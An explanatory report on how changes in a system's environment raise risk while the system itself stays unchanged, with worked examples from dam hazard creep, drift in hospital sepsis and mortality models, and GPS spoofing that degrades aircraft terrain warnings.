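# How changes in a system's environment affect its safety, and how to monitor them

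## How can a system become less safe when nothing inside it has changed?

Safety engineers judge a machine, a computer program or an organisation by what it is likely to do in the conditions in which people use it. If those conditions change later, the system can become less safe even though it has stayed the same. For example, the chance of harm can rise when heavier rain falls above a dam, or when a hospital begins to admit patients unlike the ones its software's developers had in mind. Research on this problem comes from systems engineering, the statistics of software reliability and the regulation of aircraft and cars, and more recently from people who assess AI models.

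### The basic terms

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for working out how a system could cause losses. It defines a system as a set of components that act together towards a common goal. An assessor draws a system boundary around the things under assessment. The environment is everything outside that boundary that affects the system or is affected by it, including laws, customers, prices, other people's machines and the weather. *Towards a System of Systems Concepts* (Ackoff, 1971) used a narrower definition, which includes only things that can alter the system's own state. That leaves out too much for safety, because a town next to a chemical plant may have no effect on the plant, but the plant can harm the people who live there.

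A system's internal structure consists of the parts inside its boundary, their connections and the rules by which they act and adapt. An adaptive system, such as an organisation or a learning program, can change its behaviour in response to its environment while its internal structure stays the same.

A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. In Leveson and Thomas's example of a nuclear power plant, the hazard is a release of radioactive material. Whether anyone dies from the release also depends on the wind direction, which the plant's engineers cannot control, and the distance to the nearest city, which they probably cannot change. *Safer Complex Systems* (McDermid, Burton and colleagues, 2021) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, and harm as physical injury or damage to people's health.

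Under these definitions, nobody can tell whether a system is safe by examining the system alone. Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with an aircraft accident. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after touchdown but are dangerous in the air, so the software blocks them until it detects signs of a landing, such as weight on the wheels and how fast they are spinning. On one very wet runway, the wheels skimmed over the water. The software did not register a landing, so the pilots could not use the reversers, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill. No component had failed, and the same aircraft would presumably have stopped on a dry runway.

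Engineers therefore call safety an emergent property, meaning that it comes from how a system's parts interact with each other and with their surroundings. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that this holds for AI as well. A model's scores on tests of fairness, alignment or robustness describe one component of a system. Good scores are necessary, but they do not show that the whole system is safe in use.

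### Expected harm

In probability theory, risk is the expected value of harm, a definition that *Definitions and Terminology* traces to a paper by the mathematician Abraham de Moivre in 1711. For a system that people use in several different conditions, the sum looks like this:

expected harm = sum over all conditions e of p(e) × q(e) × c(e)

Here p(e) is the share of uses that take place in condition e, q(e) is the chance of an accident in one such use, and c(e) is the harm if an accident happens there. Published schemes use much the same parts under other names. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) starts with the rate of a traffic scenario, then considers the probability that the car behaves dangerously, then that it collides, then that someone is injured. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) explains that the road vehicle standards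 ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 split risk into severity, exposure (being in a situation where a failure would be dangerous) and controllability (whether the people involved can react in time to avoid harm).

The system determines q, but its environment can change p and c or add a condition that nobody listed. In software, for example, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) considers a simplified program that always gives the same response to the same demand. Each demand either always fails or never fails, so q is 1 or 0, and the overall failure probability is the share of demands that are failing ones. That share depends on what users ask for, which reliability engineers call the operational profile, so two groups of users can get different failure rates from identical copies of the program.

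To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose that c is the same in all conditions and that bad conditions rise from 1% of use to 10%.

| Conditions | Chance of an accident per use (q) | Share of use before | Accidents per 10 million uses before | Share of use after | Accidents per 10 million uses after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 in 10 million | 99% | 0.99 | 90% | 0.90 |
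| Bad | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 1.00 | 10% | 10.00 |
| All | | | 1.99 | | 10.90 |

The accident rate rises about 5.5 times, even though q is the same in both rows. Half of the accidents already happened in bad conditions when those conditions made up one use in a hundred. The operator would probably not learn of the change from accidents, because at 10.9 accidents per 10 million uses, an operator with 100,000 uses a year waits about nine years on average for one. If the operator counted how often conditions were bad, the shift from one use in a hundred to one in ten would show up within weeks.

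A change in c alters expected harm without altering the number of releases. If the town beside the chemical plant grows until each release injures twice as many people, expected harm doubles.

A system can also meet conditions that are missing from the list. Leveson and Thomas describe a rental car company in coastal Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The region depends on car ferries, and when the ferries moved, the device disabled the rental cars parked on board. The ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Leveson and Thomas mention no injuries, only a loss of service, but a missing condition can also be dangerous. If a new condition makes up one use in a thousand and has an accident chance of one in a thousand, it adds ten accidents per 10 million uses to the table above, slightly more than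 the tenfold rise in bad conditions added.

The system fixes q only if the chance of an accident is roughly constant within each condition. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) states this assumption openly. Its method estimates how often a machine-learning component fails in each situation and weights the results by how often the situations occur. If "bad weather" comes to mean worse storms than before, q in that row rises although the system is the same, and the remedy is to split the row. But each new situation needs its own evidence, and the number of situations grows quickly. Rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night make eight situations in the paper's example, and ten such two-way distinctions would make 1,024. The system can also affect c, since a car's seat belts change how much harm a crash does. But once an assessor has described the conditions finely enough and held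 the system constant, only the environment can change the total.

### Drift outside, drift inside, and a change of standard

Environment drift is a change outside the system's boundary that makes the conditions of use differ from those the assessors assumed. Ordinary events can cause it. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), which deals with AI systems that act in the physical world, describes a shared site where, over two quarters, the wireless signal gets worse as people add devices, the cleaning contractor switches to another product, and a firmware update changes a time limit in the lift's communications. Each component still does what its owner intends, but nobody coordinated the changes, and the system as a whole can become less safe.

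The same thing happens in software. AI agents use "skills", which are reusable procedures for carrying out tasks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of these skills, warns that an unmodified skill can begin to misbehave when the tools, interfaces and data formats around it change. An attacker can exploit this by tampering with the skill's surroundings rather than the skill itself.

Practical drift is a gradual change in how people operate a system. It happens inside the system's boundary and uses up the safety margin. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, distinguish it from environment drift. Their example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a neural network to estimate its position and follow the runway centreline. To get more aircraft through in clear, dry weather, operators might let the aircraft stray further from the line before the safeguards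 cut in. If no accident follows, the practice continues, and they may loosen something else. Denney and Pai compare this to driving at the speed of the surrounding traffic when everyone is over the limit. Environment drift in the same example would be water or dirt hiding the centreline markings more often than the assessors expected. Their calculations can revise the estimated risk for either kind of drift.

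In the formula, practical drift raises q, and environment drift raises p or c. The two compound. Suppose looser operation doubles the accident chance in bad conditions, to 1 in 50,000. If bad conditions stay at 1% of use, this raises the overall rate in the table by half. The change in conditions alone raises the rate 5.5 times. Together they raise it 10.5 times, which is more than the two factors multiplied, because the safeguard that operators loosened while conditions were good is now the one used most.

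The remedy depends on whether the robot or its environment has changed. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes rules for robots after certification. If the robot's own behaviour departs from what its certifiers approved, it loses some of its authority to act. If the robot is the same but the environment has drifted, the paper prescribes recertification or a revision of the conditions in which the robot may work, because the old certificate no longer measures anything useful. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because the extra risk begins on the day the conditions change, and a review takes time. *ARC-2* requires an immediate safe transition when a robot abruptly leaves its permitted area, but slow drift only starts a review. Keeping the robot out of the bad conditions during that review would lower p at once, whatever caused the change.

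A system can also stop being acceptably safe because society accepts less risk, which is different from both kinds of drift. *Risk Management Core* (2023), on automated driving, distinguishes actual risk from accepted risk and treats risk management as repeatedly bringing the two into line. McDermid and colleagues call the acceptability of risk a social construct. As an example of a codified limit, they give the one for civil aircraft, which is no more than one catastrophic event in a billion flying hours. Suppose a regulator allows 5 accidents per 10 million uses, and the system in the table has 1.99. If the regulator cuts the limit to 1, the system fails the test, even though it harms no more people than before. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) points out that where the limit should lie is a moral and political question that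 engineers can inform but cannot settle.

McDermid and colleagues define safety as freedom from *unacceptable* risk, so by their definition a stricter limit on risk can make an unchanged system unsafe. It is clearer to call a system "less safe" only when its expected harm has risen. When only the limit has changed, it is clearer to say that the judgement of whether the system's risk is acceptable has changed.

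### Where the boundary lies

Whether a change counts as inside or outside a system depends on where the assessor draws the boundary, and different assessors draw it differently. Ackoff wrote that an architect treats a house and its heating as one system, while a mechanical engineer may treat the heating as the system and the house as its environment. A social psychologist treats the house as the environment of a family. McDermid and colleagues find the same problem in automated driving. Someone who tests how well a vehicle functions may regard it as a set of electronic components, but someone who runs a mobility service has to include other traffic and the city's infrastructure in the system. The service operator would therefore count a new road layout as a change inside the system, while the tester would count it as a change in the environment.

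In the Washington ferries case, whether the system or its environment changed depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. For the rental company, the system was the car, and a moving ferry was an outside condition it had not allowed for. For the ferry operator, the ferries had stayed the same, but their environment had changed because the cars had a new device. If the system includes both cars and ferries, then the system itself changed.

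Whether "nothing inside it has changed" is true depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. The idea still has meaning, since the cars end up stuck on the deck wherever anyone draws the line. But the boundary affects who has to notice the change, which is a reason to distrust convenient boundaries. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a company, RobotCorp, that uses an AI coding agent. RobotCorp vouches for the agent as configured, but treats the supplier's base model as part of the environment, along with the internet and the law. If the supplier altered the model, RobotCorp could truthfully report an outside change, although most people would say that the agent had become a different agent. The paper proposes stating in the safety argument what is inside the boundary, what is environment and what is out of scope.

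Leveson and Thomas suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the system boundary should include the parts the designers have some control over. This is reasonable for engineers, but it does not help with hazards that fall between two owners. Judge, Elahi and colleagues, in *Beyond the limits of knowledge*, add that people who want a manageable problem tend to define a system by its physical or organisational limits rather than by its purpose, and so lose sight of what matters outside. The systems theorists Hall and Fagen warned early on that specifying the environment could be as hard as specifying the system, and Kasianiuk (2021), in *On a system–environment relationship in scientific inquiry*, argues that many researchers since then have not given the environment the same attention. At a minimum, an assessor who compares a system's safety at two dates has to use the same boundary for both.

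### Systems that adapt

Adaptive systems pose another difficulty: their behaviour changes, so something inside them seems to have changed too. Ackoff's example of a heating system with a thermostat partly resolves this. The system turns on below the set temperature and off above it, and it can react to any one event in only one way. Ackoff counts it as adaptive but incapable of learning. In a colder winter the heating runs for longer. If long running overheats the boiler, the danger has grown even though the rule is the same. The formula covers this case without adjustment, because cold days have become more frequent while q on a cold day is unchanged. Ackoff also noted that the room's temperature can count as part of the system or as part of its environment, so the boundary problem arises here too.

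Organisations are harder to classify. Dulac and colleagues discuss aircraft carriers, which other researchers had studied in peacetime and held up as models of reliability. In peacetime a carrier can delay or cancel flights in bad weather without major consequences. In war, the goals of the wider military operation, such as speed, take priority over the carrier's own, and the crew's safety may no longer come first. The ship and crew may be the same, but whether the rules have changed depends on whether the standing orders already included the wartime priorities. There is little evidence that carriers become less safe in combat. Dulac and colleagues found no statistics comparing accident rates in peace and war, and one of the two incidents they cite instead, the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner, involved a cruiser. Outside pressure can also gradually change everyday working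 habits, as in the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's model of work that migrates towards the limit of safe operation. In that case, environment drift has caused practical drift.

When a program keeps learning while in use, a change outside it can also cause a change inside it. Its learning procedure may be fixed, but new data alter the numbers that determine what it does, and those numbers are part of the rules it follows. Checking that the software is identical to the certified version is bound to fail for such systems, so Eide and Holt instead check whether the program has stayed within a range of changes that someone approved beforehand.

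## How have natural and social changes affected systems that stayed the same?

A dam may stay much as it was built for decades. If a sound dam becomes more dangerous, the cause is usually a change in the valley below it or in the rainfall upstream.

### Hazard creep

US regulators classify dams by how much harm a failure would do. The Association of State Dam Safety Officials gives the usual definitions in *Dam Safety in the States* (2024). If a high-hazard dam fails, it will kill people and destroy a lot of property. A significant-hazard dam will destroy a lot of property if it fails, and a low-hazard dam will do little damage. "Hazard" here means the size of the possible harm, unlike in the nuclear plant example above. The rating doesn't depend on the dam's condition, so even a new, well-built dam is high-hazard if it sits above a town.

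Hazard creep is a rise in the harm a dam could cause as people change the land around it. In a typical case described by the American Society of Civil Engineers (2026), the land below a dam is rural when the dam is built but may contain houses, schools and day-care centres 30 to 50 years later. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) says in *Risk Exposure and Residual Risk Related to Dams* (2018) that regulators may then have to move the dam into a higher class, even if its condition has not changed.

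In the formula for expected harm, new residents raise c. If the number of people in the path of a flood grows from 5 to 500, the dam's chance of failing has to fall to a hundredth of its earlier value to keep the expected number of deaths the same. A higher class therefore often brings stricter rules, such as more frequent inspections and a larger spillway (the channel that carries excess water past the dam). The new residents are also in danger even if the dam doesn't fail. In a severe storm, the operators may release a lot of water to prevent a failure, and FEMA warns that these releases can flood the land downstream.

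State regulators counted 9,525 high-hazard dams in 2005 and 13,421 in 2023, a rise of 41%. A dam is high-hazard if its failure would kill people, so these counts measure possible harm rather than deaths. The Association of State Dam Safety Officials attributes the growth to building downstream. Including dams that states do not regulate, the total was 15,629 in 2020, according to FEMA's *The National Dam Safety Program Biennial Report to the United States Congress* (2022), and about 16,745 in 2025, according to the Association's *Roadmap to Reducing Dam Safety Risks*.

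The totals also don't show exactly when the danger grew, because regulators can take decades to notice it. The public radio station KGOU reported, in *State Water Regulator Works To Reclassify Risks Of Decades-Old Oklahoma Dams*, that many of Oklahoma's classifications were 20 or 30 years old when the state got money for an aerial survey. The survey identified about 600 dams classified as low-hazard that no longer appeared to be. After mapping and site visits, the regulator concluded that about 30 of them needed a new class. The risk from those 30 had risen when people moved in, but the official count didn't reflect it until after the survey. Part of the national increase may likewise come from regulators reclassifying dams because of houses built long before 2005.

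A reclassified dam usually does not meet the standards for its new class, according to the Virginia Department of Conservation and Recreation. The owner then often has to pay for changes to the structure.

The Texas State Soil and Water Conservation Board's *Progress Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) covers 2,038 flood-control dams, including 754 that are high-hazard. Of those 754, 609 need an upgrade or rehabilitation to meet current safety criteria, at a cost of about $4.8 billion, or nearly $8 million each. The board does not say how many need work because of hazard creep, and some may simply be old or have been built to weaker standards. It completed nine such projects in the year. At that pace, finishing all 609 would take more than 65 years, and more dams would presumably need work in the meantime.

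FEMA's definition of hazard creep also includes development and deforestation upstream, which make more of each storm's rain run off into the reservoir. These changes raise p by making large floods more frequent, whereas houses built below the dam raise the harm that a flood would do.

### More frequent floods

A 100-year flood is one that has a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any given year. The US Geological Survey (USGS) explains in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* that hydrologists estimate such probabilities from the highest flow in each past year at a measuring station on the river. If the yearly chance is p and the years are independent, the chance of at least one such flood in n years is

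1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance of at least one 1-in-100-year flood in 30 years is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. Florida's Lake Worth Drainage District gives homeowners the same figure as the chance of a flood during a 30-year mortgage. If a flood of that size becomes a 1-in-50-year event, the chance rises to 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. The expected number of such floods doubles, from 0.3 to 0.6, but the chance of at least one less than doubles because more 30-year periods contain two or more. For rarer floods, the chance nearly doubles too. If a 1-in-1,000-year flood becomes a 1-in-500-year flood, the 30-year chance rises from 3.0% to 5.8%.

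So a dam that can withstand any flood smaller than the old 100-year flood has become much more likely to fail within 30 years, even though the dam itself hasn't changed. Its owner may well see no sign of this, because even at the new frequency there is a 55% chance that 30 years will pass without a flood of that size.

Two floods close together are weaker evidence of a change than they seem. The American Society of Civil Engineers describes a small historic town that had 1,000-year storms in both 2016 and 2018. For a given town and a given three-year period, the chance of two or more years with such a storm is about 3 in a million. But nobody chose this town in advance. Among 10,000 places with independent weather, a pair of 1,000-year storms within three years would occur somewhere about once every 50 years by chance. The town's storms may still reflect a changing climate, or an estimate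 that was wrong from the start, but the two storms alone are not enough to show either.

A flood estimate can also change when the river has not. A longer record of yearly peaks may show that the "100-year flood" was always a 1-in-50-year flood. Earthquake estimates change in the same way, according to FEMA, because geologists keep discovering faults near existing dams. In both cases, assessors learn that the dam was never as safe as they thought. The owner has to respond whether the environment has changed or only the estimate has. One quick measure FEMA mentions is keeping the reservoir lower until the dam is repaired.

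### Sepsis alerts at the start of COVID-19

Changes in the environment can affect how often both dams and hospital prediction software face difficult conditions. For the software, they can also change what the data mean. A river level of five metres puts the same load on a dam in any year, but a fever in March 2020 suggested different illnesses from a fever in March 2019.

In 2018, Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The model alerts staff when the score is high, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many.

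Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked whether the nurses' impression matched the data. They aligned the model's scores from 24 hospitals in four health systems, from November 2019 to April 2020, by the date of the first COVID-19 case. They applied the same alert threshold everywhere and counted at most one alert per patient per day. They compared the week that began three weeks before the first case with the week that began three weeks after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The share of patients who set off an alert each day more than doubled, from 9% to 21%, and rose to 23% over the next two weeks. Larger hospitals generally saw an increase, while smaller ones varied more.

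Part of the rise in the share could have had little to do with the model, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the healthier patients were missing. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts spread over 6,634 patients would give a share of 14%, not 21%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than before, patients the model wrongly flagged, or both.

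Wong and colleagues could not say which, because they did not measure the model's accuracy. Many COVID-19 patients were in real danger. More than a quarter of those in hospital during the first wave went to intensive care or died. An alert for such a patient could be correct but unhelpful, because hospitals had built their responses to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections. The study does establish that the nurses were right about the number of alerts, but it did not measure harm to patients, either from the extra alerts or from Michigan's decision to turn them off.

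### Three kinds of dataset shift

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it meets in use. It is a change in how often each combination of signs and outcome occurs. That frequency can be written in two ways:

p(signs, outcome) = p(signs) × p(outcome given signs) = p(outcome) × p(signs given outcome)

The simplest kind of change is in the inputs. For example, the hospital may admit more elderly patients, while an elderly patient with a given set of signs has the same chance of sepsis as before. A model that learned the right risk for these patients still estimates it correctly. But if its training data included very few of them, its errors on them now matter more.

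A disease can also become more or less common while the patients who have it look the same as ever. Suppose a model flags 60% of patients with sepsis and 10% of patients without it. Among 1,000 patients, a rise in sepsis from 2% to 7% has these effects:

| | Sepsis in 2% of patients | Sepsis in 7% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 12 | 42 |
| False alerts | 98 | 93 |
| All alerts | 110 | 135 |
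| Share of alerts that are correct | 11% | 31% |
| Missed cases | 8 | 28 |

The model distinguishes patients with sepsis from those without it as well as before. Staff get more alerts, and a larger share of them are correct, but the model misses more than three times as many cases. Its risk estimates are also too low. By Bayes' rule, each patient's odds of having sepsis should rise in proportion to the odds of sepsis in the hospital. If sepsis goes from 2% to 4% of patients, a patient whose estimated risk is 10% has an actual risk of about 18%.

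The third kind is a change in how signs relate to the outcome, which makes a model wrong even if it learned the old relationship well. COVID-19 caused such a change by giving many people fever and laboured breathing without bacterial sepsis. Doctors can also cause one by treating infections earlier, so that fewer patients with early signs go on to develop sepsis.

The kinds of dataset shift overlap in practice, and the pandemic probably involved all of them. A hospital can see a change in the inputs immediately, but it cannot check the link between inputs and illness until the diagnoses arrive. A locked model always gives the same score to the same inputs, so its error for each combination of signs and true illness is fixed. In the formula for expected harm, each combination is a condition, and any kind of dataset shift changes p but not q.

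### Changes in tests and paperwork

A pandemic is an extreme case, but more recent work has found that ordinary changes in how a hospital runs can also affect a system. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) built a model to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They used the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards in seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. To imitate real use, they trained the model on patients from 2010 to 2018 and tested it on patients from 2019 and 2020.

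They then looked for shifts by comparing the model's outputs for different groups of patients, which can be done before outcomes are known. They found shifts by age, by whether patients came from a nursing home or another acute hospital, and by type of hospital, but not by sex. A model trained in academic hospitals carried over to community hospitals, but one trained in community hospitals did not carry over to academic ones.

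Two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of the troponin test, which detects heart damage, and this caused no detectable shift. At another hospital, the number of tests changed for BNP, a marker of heart failure, and D-dimer, a marker of blood clots. Both changes caused shifts, and the model became worse for several groups of patients, as measured by AUROC. This is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen patient who survived. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. For respiratory diseases, the score fell by 0.12, a large drop.

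A change in how often doctors ordered a test harmed the model's performance, while a better test did not, probably because a missing result is informative. If doctors order a D-dimer test only when they suspect a clot, the model can use a missing result as evidence that they did not suspect one. Once the hospital changes its ordering habits, a missing result means something different. An apparent change in the inputs can therefore also be a change in the link between signs and outcome.

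Subasri and colleagues detected no shift in Toronto over the COVID-19 pandemic period as a whole. They detected one only in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown, and only when they looked at two weeks at a time, because averaging over several months hid it.

The study also reports that retraining the model after each detected shift raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with not retraining it. This is hard to believe. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the model without retraining would have scored 0.56 at best, barely better than chance, in a period when the study's own detector found no overall shift. The finding that some updating helped is more plausible than the size of the gain.

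The Toronto model made no decisions about real patients. The study includes deaths only as the outcome to predict, so its results measure the model's performance, not harm.

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems through 18 to 24 months of use by doctors in one large healthcare organisation. One predicted which ward patients would need intensive care, one predicted sepsis, one supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and one estimated risk from scans. Kopanitsa excluded any system that its operators had retrained or adjusted during that time, so the study is close to a direct test of what happens to software that stays the same.

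All four got worse, and the earliest and most consistent change was in calibration, meaning whether the predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. One measure is the calibration slope, which should be 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, so patients with very high predicted risks do better than predicted and those with very low predicted risks do worse.

| System | Slope before use | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later | AUROC before use | AUROC, first 6 months | AUROC, later |
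|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Sepsis | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Diagnosis | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Scans | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have seen almost nothing wrong with the first two systems for six months. AUROC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. If a model halved every patient's predicted risk, its AUROC would stay the same, but far fewer patients would cross the alert threshold.

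Kopanitsa then compared the fall in calibration with changes in the patients and the hospital's routines. In the intensive care and sepsis systems, the fall was most strongly associated with missing inputs, such as recent vital signs or laboratory results that had not come back yet. In the other two systems, it was usually most strongly associated with which inputs were available or missing. The patients' demographics had almost no association with the fall in any system, while how common the outcome was had a modest association in the first two.

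Disease frequency hardly changed in these four systems, so the results don't show that such changes matter less than paperwork. For the intensive care model, the frequency stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%, too small a change to do much damage. Kopanitsa warns against reading the result as evidence that population change is irrelevant, and describes the links as associations, not causes.

When an alert works, staff treat the patient early and the predicted emergency may never happen, in which case the prediction counts as wrong. Kopanitsa raises this problem for any later audit that relies on outcomes. It could explain some of the decline here, since the two systems that prompted staff to act on patients at immediate risk also lost the most calibration. It does not easily explain why calibration kept falling after the first six months, unless staff were increasingly responding to the systems.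 The study measured performance and data quality, but not patients' outcomes.

A software supplier's system is only the model, so the supplier would class late laboratory results and new forms as environment drift. A hospital that also treats only the model as the system risks overlooking changes that its own managers made and could reverse.

### One model in four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, with scores from real use between 2023 and 2025. The second version did better than the first in all four systems, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

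This study compares different places rather than different dates, but moving a model to a new hospital raises the same problem as keeping it in a hospital that changes. The comparison is imperfect because each health system had tuned its copy of the model on its own past patients, though if anything that should have reduced the differences.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | AUROC | Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged encounters with sepsis |
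|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

MetroHealth has the best AUROC, but its alerts are less often correct than those in Oregon, where the model is worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. This is because sepsis is more than three times as common among the Oregon patients. If it were as common at MetroHealth and the model's error rates there stayed the same, about half of the flagged encounters would be real cases. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, so it would have caught fewer with MetroHealth's threshold of 35.

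Differences in how common sepsis is cannot alone explain the differences in AUROC, since AUROC does not change when a disease becomes more common but presents in the same way, so the patients must have differed in other ways. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting infections that patients already have when they arrive than those that begin in hospital, which tend to be more complicated. Michigan and Oregon are referral centres with sicker patients and longer stays. Hospital routines also mattered, because the model is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available. The study excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases for this reason, compared with 10% of Emory's.

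Using the model may have affected these results too, but in the opposite direction from Kopanitsa's example. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt staff to do both, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis was about as common after the new version arrived as before, so the effect was probably small.

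The study was not designed to measure deaths or other harm, so it does not show whether patients at Michigan fared worse because of the model's lower accuracy there. It does suggest that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version of the model, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still running the first.

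## How have political conflict and new technology outside a system affected its safety?

The people who built houses below dams, or changed which blood tests a hospital ordered, affected the safety of a dam or a computer model unintentionally. Armed forces disrupt satellite navigation deliberately, although they usually target drones and missiles rather than nearby airliners.

### Jamming and spoofing

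Aircraft calculate their position from satellite radio signals. A system of satellites that provides these signals is called a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), and the best known is the US Global Positioning System (GPS). The satellites are more than 20,000 km away, so their signals are very weak when they reach an aircraft, and a transmitter on the ground can easily overpower them.

Jamming transmits radio signals that stop a satellite navigation receiver from picking up the satellites. Spoofing transmits counterfeit satellite signals, which can make the receiver calculate a false position or time. Engineers had long known that receivers were vulnerable to both, but according to Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, this only became a problem for aircraft and ships after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Cheaper technology has made the problem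 worse. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, reports in *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference (RFI)* (2026) that jamming devices are now small and easy to get.

Crews usually notice jamming at once, because equipment stops working. Spoofing is harder to detect, since cockpit displays may show a wrong position without any warning. For this reason, IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) rates spoofing as the greater risk.

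### From a false position to a distrusted warning

An aircraft's terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground and plays a spoken warning, such as "Pull up!", if there is a mountain ahead. If GPS spoofing gives the system a false position, it can play this warning when the aircraft is at a safe height, or give no warning in front of a real mountain. OPSGROUP, a network of people who work in flight operations, set up a working group on spoofing in 2024. A summary of the group's findings for a meeting of ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, described the damage to terrain warnings as the greatest safety concern, partly because the system does not work correctly after spoofing even when GPS has returned.

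Pilots learn to trust their instruments and follow standard procedures, which require an immediate evasive manoeuvre after a terrain warning. *GPS Interference*, a set of slides by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains that repeated false warnings force the crew to either ignore them or carry out the manoeuvre each time. Pilots cannot turn the volume down, but a commercial pilot told Hunt that crews sometimes use a switch to silence the terrain alarms, which presumably silences true ones too.

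OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing WorkGroup 2024* (July 2024) warned that crews were getting used to ignoring terrain warnings they had once always followed. The working group feared that a crew could ignore a true warning and hit a mountain, but did not report that this had happened. The FAA's guide for pilots, which RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026) summarises, lists mistrust of cockpit systems and late or inaccurate responses to alerts among the possible effects on crews.

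If the system is the aircraft and its crew, the outside change ends where the false signal reaches the aircraft's aerial. The receiver and warning system process the signal as they always have. The crew adapt when they start responding to warnings differently. This may be sensible at first, because a crew over the Black Sea may have good reason to think a warning is false, and a sudden climb in busy airspace is also dangerous. It becomes practical drift when the crew keep the habit on flights where nobody is spoofing.

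Some invented numbers illustrate how much the crew's response matters. Suppose that aircraft come dangerously close to terrain once in a million flights, and that the warning always sounds when they do. If it also sounds falsely nine times in a million flights, one warning in ten is true. If spoofing adds a false warning on one flight in a thousand, only about one warning in a thousand is true. If crews then fail to act on 10% of true warnings instead of 1%, they hit terrain ten times as often. When the spoofing stops, one warning in ten is true again, but crews may take much longer to return to acting on warnings as they did before. The FAA also says, in a guide that Hunt quotes, that trust in these systems can be hard to regain.

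### Two fatal crashes

GPS interference can also contribute to a crash when nobody ignores a warning. On 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines flight from Baku was approaching Grozny in Russia. According to the preliminary investigation that Hunt summarises, the pilots lost GPS and reported "pull up" warnings, and fog made it difficult to land using radio beacons. They turned back after two failed attempts. On the way back, the aircraft lost its main flight controls and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing at least 38 of the 67 people on board. In October 2025, President Vladimir Putin said that Russian missiles fired at a Ukrainian drone had exploded near the aircraft and caused the crash.

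Benoit Figuet, whose company tracks GPS interference, told Hunt that interference was not the main cause but had kept the aircraft from landing at its destination. Ramsey Faragher of the Royal Institute of Navigation thought that without it the aircraft would very likely have landed an hour earlier. If they are right, the interference caused harm by keeping the aircraft in the air longer while air defences were firing.

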